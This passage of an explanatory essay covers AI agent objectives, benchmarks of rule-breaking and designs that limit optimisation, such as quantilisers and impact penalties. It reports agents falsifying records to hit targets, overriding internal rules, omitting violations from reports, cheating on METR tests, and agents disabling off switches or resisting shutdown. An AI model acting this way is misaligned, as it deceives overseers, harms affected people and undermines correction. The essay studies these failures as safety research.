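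In 2023, the fisheries department also used new data to lower the threshold for a dangerously small cod stock from about 790,000 tonnes to 260,000, according to *Northern Cod Fishery Recovery* (2025) by the campaign group Oceana Canada. The change moved cod out of the critical zone without adding any fish. The new threshold may be more accurate, but as with the recalculated forest figure, an agent could have earned a reward for the change without doing anything.

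### Limits that held

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, avoided several of these problems. Fairly few companies made the chemicals it limited, and workable substitutes existed. When emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, rose again after 2012, atmospheric measurements revealed it.

The same treaty now covers HFC-23. Its 2016 Kigali Amendment requires countries that join to make sure plants destroy the gas as far as practicable. A plant gains nothing from making more of the gas if it has to destroy it at its own expense.

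### Early experiments on AI agents

Researchers can run AI agents through the same situation many times and change one thing, which regulators can't do with organisations. Pan and colleagues, whose traffic agent learned to block a ramp, found that performance on the true goal sometimes dropped sharply once agents passed a certain level of capability. Tests on slightly weaker agents would have given little warning of the drop.

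Piatti and colleagues (2024) tested language models on shared resources in a simulation called GovSim. Five copies of a model share a fishery, a pasture or a river that their factories pollute. In the fishery, a lake starts with 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever the agents leave doubles each month, up to 100 tonnes. The fishery can last forever if each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, but if each takes 12, they empty the lake in the third month.

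All but the strongest of the 15 models failed to manage the resources sustainably, and even the best made them last the full year in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when they could talk to each other, and when the prompt made them consider what would happen if everyone else did what they were planning to do. These models are now well out of date, so how often they succeeded is weak evidence of how often current models would.

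### Losing track of a limit

In GovSim, each agent could gain by taking more than its share. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the competition and tested whether a single model could keep its own objectives in balance. They gave two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, four tasks of 100 steps each and ran each task ten times.

| Task | What the models did |
|---|---|
| Harvest a resource that regrows | GPT-4o mini harvested too little, and Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much |
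| Keep one quantity near a target | Both mostly succeeded |
| Keep two quantities near their targets | Both sometimes pushed one far past its target |
| Increase two totals, each with diminishing returns | Both tended to increase one and neglect the other |

In one run of the third task, GPT-4o mini finished with a quantity almost 11,000 units above its target of 100. In one run of the fourth task, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into one total from the eleventh step onwards and ended with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. A hint about balancing the two totals helped but didn't eliminate the failures.

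The models in these tasks had accurate readings, clear and appropriate targets, and sound incentives. They often did well at first, but in two runs of the third task, runaway behaviour began only at steps 42 and 67, so a 40-step test would have missed it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have started copying their own recent actions, or defaulted to assuming that more is better. They don't report overall failure rates, and they tested only two older models, so the results show that this failure can happen but not how common it is now.

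### Rules against performance targets

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested much stronger models on simulated office work. In each of its 40 scenarios, an agent has ethical, legal or safety rules to follow and a performance target that conflicts with them. In one, the agent must invite at least 50 patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. It can report the shortfall or falsify records.

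Each scenario comes in two versions. In one, the agent is told that it must reach the target, and in the other it is told only what depends on reaching it. Four language models judged whether the agent had deliberately broken a rule. The benchmark dates from December 2025, and the researchers have since added newer models. The table gives the share of runs with a deliberate violation for 5 of the 12 models tested.

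| Model | Must reach the target | Knows what depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 25% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 37.5% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.5% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 69.2% | 56.4% |

A direct order to reach the target made only a small difference to how often agents broke the rules. Among 473 pairs of runs that differed only in wording, agents broke the rules in both versions 109 times, only with the direct order 50 times, and only without it 30 times. The setting could matter much more. Agents broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when they checked experimental data for a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when they did nearly the same job for a grant renewal.

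When Li and colleagues later asked the models to judge their own violations, the models rated between 61% and 96% of them unethical, depending on the model, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain most of the violations. Newer models weren't reliably better. The researchers compared nine models with their predecessors and found lower violation rates in five and higher rates in four, though most of the changes were small enough to be chance. The clearest changes were increases, from 40% to 62.8% for Grok and from 6.3% to 21.2% for GPT.

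Every version includes a target, so the experiment can't show how often the agents would have broken the rules without one. No human checked the judges' scores, although at least three of the four judges agreed in 96.5% of runs. Li and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test and warn against using it to estimate how often agents misbehave in real use.

### Where the rule is and how hard the agent tries

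*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) varied the pressure on the agent. It tested 12 open models in seven simulated organisations, on 97 ordinary assignments that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule. Nobody was available to grant an exception, so the agent had to either stop and report back or break the rule. In some runs the user stated the rule, and in others the same rule appeared only in an internal document.

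In half of these runs, the agent was told to keep going until the task was complete, and if it stopped early, an automatic message sent it back to work, up to six times. A program checked whether the agent had changed whatever the rule protected.

| Where the rule was | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

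The agents had nearly always seen the document rules they broke. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations with persistence, the rule had appeared on screen before the agent first used a work tool. In 87 of 98 sampled cases of these violations, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning. Agents most often gave the user's goal as their reason for overriding the rule.

Persistence is a mild form of optimisation pressure. Half of the additional violations came before any automatic message, so the opening instructions alone had an effect. But the choice of model mattered more than persistence. With persistence, GLM 5.3 broke 1% of the document rules and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%.

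These results suggest that a designer shouldn't tell the fertiliser agent to maximise output while leaving the nitrogen cap only in the plant's permit. Adding the cap to the instruction would take almost no effort, but adding every rule that applies to a real plant would be harder. An agent that follows only the rules in its instruction would treat the rest much as it treats harms missing from its objective.

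### When cheating unsettles the measurement

Agents can also make their capabilities hard to measure by cheating on tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated on the tasks. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Another way of handling the cheating gave 71 hours.

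METR didn't consider these figures for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, and the difference comes from how people classify the model's behaviour. If a regulator had capped the time horizon of publicly available models at 100 hours, that classification would have determined whether GPT-5.6 Sol was under or over the cap.

### From test environments to the planet

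The violation rates in these experiments don't transfer to real deployments. Li et al. and Lee et al. built a conflict between goal and rule into their test scenarios, but an agent at a real plant might meet such a conflict rarely or every day. None of the experiments gave an agent a physical plant to run or a share of a planetary limit. GovSim comes closest to a shared limit, but its simulated resource doubles every month, and real ecosystems don't grow that regularly.

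A low violation rate is also less reassuring at planetary scale. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, but those runs covered only 40 scenarios, so its true failure rate across scenarios could still be as high as about 9%. If a model breaks a rule in one conflict in 10,000, copies of it that face a million conflicts will break rules about 100 times. Those violations may cluster, because identical copies are likely to fail in the same circumstances. Canada's cod limit had a similar weakness, because a single stock estimate guided the whole fishery.

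The people in the environmental cases had strong reasons to exploit a rule. The Russian plants earned money from extra waste gas, and the American counties avoided penalties. An agent has no such motive unless its objective or training creates one, but an objective of maximum output would create a similar motive. Such an agent could also exploit a rule more thoroughly than a city government that can only ask people to pollute less.

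But people can inspect an AI agent more closely than they can inspect a company. They can record all its actions, test it on invented cases and often read its reasoning. In Lee and colleagues' sample, a monitor could have found the rule in the agent's notes before most of the violations. The agents' final reports often left the violation out, so the monitor would need the full record. An agent that knew about the monitor might also write less down.

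The Montreal Protocol is an encouraging precedent for limiting a global harm, but crops have no substitute for nitrogen. Governments that set a strict cap on nitrogen would face much the same pressure that Canada faced over cod.

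## Objectives that stop short of the maximum

The limits discussed so far all apply to an agent that gains from each extra unit of output, so it keeps searching for plans that evade them. Several designs are meant to weaken that motive. The agent may accept less than the best plan it can find, be penalised for changing the world, or treat its stated objective as evidence of what the designer wanted.

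### Accepting any plan that is good enough

A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a threshold. O'Neill and colleagues recommend a version with many thresholds, taken from the Doughnut. If the fertiliser agent's threshold is 40 units, it can stop at 40, which does 16 units of harm. Making 200 units also meets the threshold but does 400 units of harm. Satisficing alone gives the agent no reason to prefer either plan, so the result depends on which acceptable plan it finds first.

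The designer could ask for 40 to 45 units instead. This target rules out the 200-unit plan, but not a plan that makes 42 units and discharges the waste where the gauge doesn't detect it.

### Choosing at random from the best ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor proposed a more careful rule, the quantiliser, at a 2016 workshop. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, presents it as a formal version of satisficing. The designer starts with a distribution of ordinary plans, such as those human managers tend to choose. The agent ranks these plans by expected output and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

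Let p(a) be the probability of plan a in ordinary practice and h(a) its harm, which is never negative. Each plan well inside the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before. A plan on the edge may gain less, and the rest drop to zero. No plan's probability exceeds p(a)/q, so

expected harm ≤ Σ (p(a)/q) × h(a) = (ordinary expected harm)/q

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans. One ruins the river, which counts as a harm of 1, and the others do no harm. The ordinary expected harm is 0.001. With q = 0.01, the agent picks at random from the ten plans with the highest output. If the ruinous plan is among them, the agent has a 1 in 10 chance of choosing it, so the expected harm is 0.1, which equals the bound of 0.001/0.01. A maximiser would always choose that plan if it had the highest output.

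The bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which plans are ruinous or why, so it covers harms that the objective leaves out, as long as ordinary plans rarely cause them. Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected output. For the guarantee to hold whichever plans are harmful, no plan can be more than 1/q times as likely as it is in ordinary practice. The agent maximises expected output by giving the highest-output plans as much probability as this limit allows.

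If ordinary plans make between 30 and 50 units, spread evenly, a stricter selection soon brings little extra output:

| q | Average output | Highest possible expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy ordinary practice) | 40 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 49 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 49.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 49.99 | 1 |

Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, suggests choosing q to maximise the guaranteed result, which is the average output minus k/q, where k is the ordinary hidden harm measured in units of output. If ruining the river is as bad as losing 1,000 units, k is 1. The guarantee is then 50 − 10q − 1/q, which reaches its maximum of 43.7 when q is about 0.32. If ruining the river is as bad as losing 10,000 units or more, the agent should copy ordinary practice.

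Best-of-n sampling, which developers already use, is close to a quantiliser. A plan can be chosen only if it is among the n samples, so the probability of choosing it is at most n times p(a). Choosing the best of 100 ordinary plans therefore has the same harm bound as a quantiliser with q = 0.01.

Quantilising can also help when some readings are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies an agent that picks at random among the states with a high measured reward. If 100 discharge settings look excellent, but two of them only because the gauge is clogged, the agent has a 2% chance of choosing a bad one. If the clogged gauge gave the best reading, a maximiser would probably choose one of those two.

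### When the bound is no help

If ordinary plans are already harmful, the bound is too loose to be useful. For example, if they do 16 units of harm on average and q = 0.01, the bound is 1,600 units, four times the harm the plant can do at full capacity.

The bound also leaves out benefits. Suppose one ordinary plan in 1,000 ruins the river and another restores a damaged one, so that their effects cancel out on average. If only the ruinous plan is in the top ten, the agent might still choose it but can no longer choose the plan that offsets it. Carey concludes that if hidden effects could be enormous in either direction, copying ordinary practice is the only strategy with any guarantee. He thinks it is still an open question whether important tasks meet the conditions that quantilising needs.

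Expected harm adds up across agents. If 1,000 plants on separate rivers each face an expected harm of 0.1, about 100 rivers are ruined, compared with one under ordinary managers. Harms that depend on several plants at once are more dangerous. Suppose a river is harmed only when all ten plants on it run near full output in the same week. If ordinary managers each run their plants that hard one week in ten, independently, all ten plants do so in the same week about once in 10 billion weeks. Ten agents that each choose from the top 10% of ordinary weekly outputs would all run near full output every week.

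One agent making ten decisions in a row has the same problem. It could quantilise over plans for the whole period, but there are far more plans to compare than single decisions. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient method for sequences of decisions, but the method assumes a form of cost independence, roughly that the hidden harm comes from each step separately.

All of this assumes that someone can describe ordinary behaviour well enough for an agent to sample from it. That is difficult for a new kind of plant, or for an agent that can do things no manager could. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantiliser more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

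### Aiming for a range of outcomes

Aspiration-based agents start from an acceptable region instead of ordinary behaviour. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024, corrected 2025), Dima, Fischer and colleagues let the designer choose several measures and a set of acceptable expected totals, called the aspiration set. For the fertiliser plant, this set could be 40 to 45 units of output with at most 21 units of river harm. The agent never combines the measures into one score.

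The agent first works out which expected totals it can reach. If any of them lie in the aspiration set, the algorithm guarantees an expected total inside that set. At each step, the agent can pick almost any action as a candidate, then balance it with others. Suppose it is aiming for 40 units, its candidate leads to 44 and another action leads to 34. It takes the candidate with probability 0.6, since 0.6 × 44 + 0.4 × 34 = 40. It then sets a new aspiration for the remaining steps, based on what has happened.

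The agent can use its freedom in picking candidate actions to be more cautious. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that resemble a default policy, or that avoid situations in which a malfunctioning agent could throw the world into disorder. They advise against maximising any of these criteria. Instead, the agent should choose at random, with the criteria making some actions more likely than others, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

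The guarantee applies only to averages, so the agent can comply and still do far too much harm in some years, as it can under a cap on expected harm. The designer can reduce this risk by adding the probability of exceeding 25 units of harm as another measure. The method also needs a model of the world with known probabilities. If nobody includes nitrous oxide among the measures, only the general safety criteria might protect against it.

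### Charging the agent for side effects

Impact penalties are meant to catch harms that nobody has listed. An early proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein was to penalise changes to a description of the world's state. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, instead penalise changes in what the agent could go on to achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary goals that the agent isn't actually pursuing. Q_i(s, a) is the best expected total reward the agent could get on goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

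R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / ΣQ_i(s, ∅)

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. Emptying a waste tank into the river would leave them worth 10, 4 and 7. The total change is 9, which is 0.3 of the 30 they would be worth if the agent did nothing. If emptying the tank earns a reward of 0.1, the agent does it at λ = 0.2, where the penalty is 0.06, but not at λ = 0.67, where the penalty is 0.2.

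Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, where an agent might irreversibly push a crate into a corner or bump into a person on its way to a goal. They generated the auxiliary goals at random, and as few as five were enough to discourage side effects. They argue that this works because many goals depend on the same things, so an action that damages the world tends to interfere with several of them.

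The penalty counts gains as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue nearly every goal, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it. But the simpler version of the method still failed the off-switch test. It compared acting now with waiting one step, and an agent that waited could still disable the switch, so the penalty was small. In the paper's example it was 1, whereas a comparison with actually being switched off would have given about 250. A planning agent can look several steps ahead to catch such delayed effects, but for slow pollution it might have to look decades ahead.

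#### Starting strict

If λ is too high, the agent does nothing useful, and if it is too low, the agent may do serious damage. The first mistake is easy to notice, and the only loss is the agent's output. Turner and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes effective.

This works only if useful plans become attractive well before disastrous ones. Suppose the agent has three options:

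| Plan | Score | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Useful | 0.6 | 1 |
| Disastrous | 1 | 10 |

If the agent maximises score minus λ times impact, it prefers the useful plan to doing nothing once λ falls below 0.6. It prefers the disastrous plan to the useful one only when λ is below 0.4/9, or about 0.044. A designer who starts with λ at 1 and repeatedly halves it will see the agent choose the useful plan at 0.5 and can stop there. Cutting λ from 0.8 to 0.04 in one step would skip the safe range, and the agent would choose the disastrous plan.

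If the disaster's measured impact is only 1.5, there is no safe range, because the disastrous plan becomes the best option at about 0.67, before the useful plan can. So the designer needs good reason to think that the measure rates disasters as far more disruptive than useful work.

#### Compared with what?

An impact penalty needs a baseline. If the penalty compares the world with its starting state, it counts changes the agent didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands, and the agent may try to prevent them. If it compares the world with what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. In an example from Turner and colleagues, a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from disposal, then disposes of it anyway to bring the world back to the baseline. They prefer to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment.

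For a working plant, "doing nothing" still needs a definition. If it means shutting every valve, an action that keeps the plant running safely could count as a large impact. If it means carrying on as usual, existing pollution counts as no impact and cleaning up the river counts as a large one. The same problem arises when companies choose their own baselines to claim reductions in harm.

### A penalty that responds to observed harm

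Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the strength of such a penalty while the agent works. Several overseers, such as smaller AI models, score each possible action, and the penalty is how far their scores differ from those for a safe fallback action. After each step, somebody records the loss, a number from 0 to 1 for how bad the result was, and the system updates λ in much the same way as the self-adjusting harm price:

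λ ← λ + η(loss − α)

Here α, the target rate of violations, replaces the cap, and η again sets how fast λ changes. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and a clean step lowers it by 0.005. One violation therefore balances 19 clean steps, which gives a rate of 1 in 20.

If λ_safe is the strength at which the agent always chooses the fallback, and λ₀ is the starting strength, the average loss over n steps is at most

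α + ((λ_safe − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

With λ_safe = 1 and the numbers above, an agent that starts with no penalty has a bound of 16% after 100 steps. Starting with the penalty at full strength lowers the bound to 6%, which is another reason to start strict.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on text adventure games in which players can lie, steal or hurt people to get ahead. These are the averages from ten runs of 100 steps in one game:

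| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The 5% target reduced the reward by about a quarter. The 15% target did not measurably reduce it, since the difference between 55.5 and 54.0 is well within the variation between runs. The language model that rated the actions for the agent also identified the violations, in separate calls, so these figures leave out any harm that the model failed to recognise.

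The method assumes that the fallback does no harm and that people can observe the harm from other actions. A fixed delay in reporting loosens the bound only temporarily, but a fast-growing agent could do a lot of damage during a long delay. The penalty also keeps falling while nothing goes wrong, so the target rate works partly as an allowance to use up. Overman and Bayati accept that the method isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes. Correcting λ afterwards would be too late if the harm were irreversible, such as the death of the only river.

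### Why a finite target may not be enough

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined telling a machine to make exactly one million paperclips. It could never be certain that it had succeeded, because it might have miscounted or have false memories. If success is all that matters to it, it will always gain a little by checking again, and it could take over more and more resources to do so.

This objection applies to an agent that maximises the probability of hitting a target. If the fertiliser agent is 99% sure it has made 50 units, and each recount removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, the first recount raises its confidence by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. The gains never reach zero. A satisficer that needs only 99% confidence can stop at once, but its objective also allows it to continue.

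A penalty for checking would also stop the maximiser. If the penalty for each recount equals a loss of 0.1 percentage points, the agent recounts once and then stops. But the penalty has to cover everything the agent might use for checking, including resources outside the plant, so the designer is again trying to measure impact.

A deadline is a simpler safeguard. If the instruction is to make 50 units by 31 December, nothing the agent does in January can change whether it succeeded. "Make 50 units as soon as possible" is riskier, because the agent could finish quickly and then keep checking its work indefinitely.

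A yearly target could also discourage endless checking. Seizing resources to confirm this year's count might provoke people to shut the plant, which would ruin next year's production. After many checks, that risk is probably greater than the remaining risk of a miscount. This would deter an agent less if it could overcome people's resistance. A yearly target also gives the agent a lasting reason to avoid being switched off, so a single target with a deadline seems safer where the work allows it.

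A satisficer might also build a maximiser to do its work, since maximising is a very effective way to reach a threshold. MIRI reports Taylor's reply that building a maximiser isn't necessarily a good way to quantilise. If one ordinary manager in a million would hand the plant over to a maximiser, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so.

That reply depends on which plans count as ordinary. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends a worry about maximisers to other decision rules, including a quantiliser that treats every option as equally ordinary. If most of the available outcomes require the agent to stay switched on, most of the top-scoring ones probably do too, so an agent that picks among them at random tends to avoid shutdown. Plans drawn from human practice would be safer, since few managers try to stop their employer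 from closing a plant.

A written target also doesn't ensure that a trained model will behave like any of these agents. The language models tested by Pihlakas and Kuriakose had clear targets and sometimes far exceeded them.

### Treating the objective as evidence

Designers write objectives with particular situations in mind, and an agent may later meet one they never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore has the agent treat its stated objective as evidence of the designer's intent. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the agent assumes the designer probably chose an objective that gives good results, by the designer's true standards, in the setting it was written for. The agent can then work backwards to estimate what the designer actually wants.

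Suppose the fertiliser plant's designer wrote "maximise output with river harm at or below 25" before anyone had invented the treatment that emits nitrous oxide. The designer may care only about the river, or about both the river and the climate. Either preference would have led to the same instruction at the old plant, so the agent can't learn from the instruction which one the designer holds, and if it considered them equally likely before reading it, it still would afterwards.

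When the treatment becomes available, the agent can compare its options under each possible aim. Assume that the extra gas is as bad as losing 40 units of output:

| Plan | Value if only the river matters | Value if the climate matters too | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old process | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| New treatment | 71 | 31 | 51 |

An agent that maximises the average chooses the treatment, while a risk-averse agent, which judges each option by its worst case, keeps the old process. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used risk-averse planning and reported that it could reduce side effects and reward hacking. However, if the designer cares only about the river, keeping the old process gives up 21 units.

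Asking the designer would avoid that drawback. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes systems that ask people about their preferences when uncertainty is high. Designers can also supply more evidence in advance. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) presents a method that estimates the overall aim from separate objectives that designers write for each of several settings. If one of the settings had included the treatment, the designer might well have mentioned the gas.

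The agent can infer an aim only if it has considered that aim as a possibility. An agent that has never linked nitrous oxide to anything people care about will be confident that the treatment is fine. An agent will also draw the wrong conclusion if the designer chose a bad objective for the original setting, perhaps because the gauge there was faulty.

### Limits that people can revise

No designer can choose the right q, λ or aspiration set for every future situation, which is a good reason to let people change the limits while the agent runs. For this to work, the agent has to grow slowly enough for people to notice problems, as with the proxy updates that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied. The agent also has to accept the change, and a maximiser of output has reason to resist a tighter limit.

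*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent that tends to protect its reward function from changes, and a modified design that still accepted correction in several toy worlds. The paper also proves that the modified design accepts correction in a broad range of worlds that meet certain conditions. Inverse reward design suggests another approach, in which an agent that is unsure what people want has less reason to resist a revised limit because the revision is useful information.

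### What each approach costs and requires

| Approach | Output given up | What the designer still needs to know about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Anything above the threshold, if the agent stops there | Which good enough plans are harmful |
| Quantilising | The gap between the best plan and the average of the top fraction | How much harm ordinary plans do, separately and together |
| Aspirations | Anything above the chosen range | Which harms to measure, and how actions affect them |
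| Impact penalty | Useful plans that change a lot | A suitable baseline, and a measure that rates disasters as high-impact |
| Self-adjusting penalty | About a quarter of the reward at the strictest target in one game | A safe fallback, and how much harm each action did |
| Inverse reward design | Plans that are bad under some possible aims | A list of possible aims that includes the right one |

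A designer could combine several of these. The fertiliser agent might aim for 40 to 45 units by the end of the year, choose among plans that resemble normal operation, and ask before using any new process. Even at 45 units, the plant's harm falls from 25 to about 20, while its output is only a tenth below the 50 units the cap allows.

An agent with such an objective would still need the cap. Quantilisers, and impact penalties that take normal operation as their baseline, protect against unusual harm, but most of the nitrogen that people fix comes from ordinary farming. An agent that copied today's fertiliser industry would do nothing unusual, but it would help keep the world at 2.7 times the nitrogen boundary.
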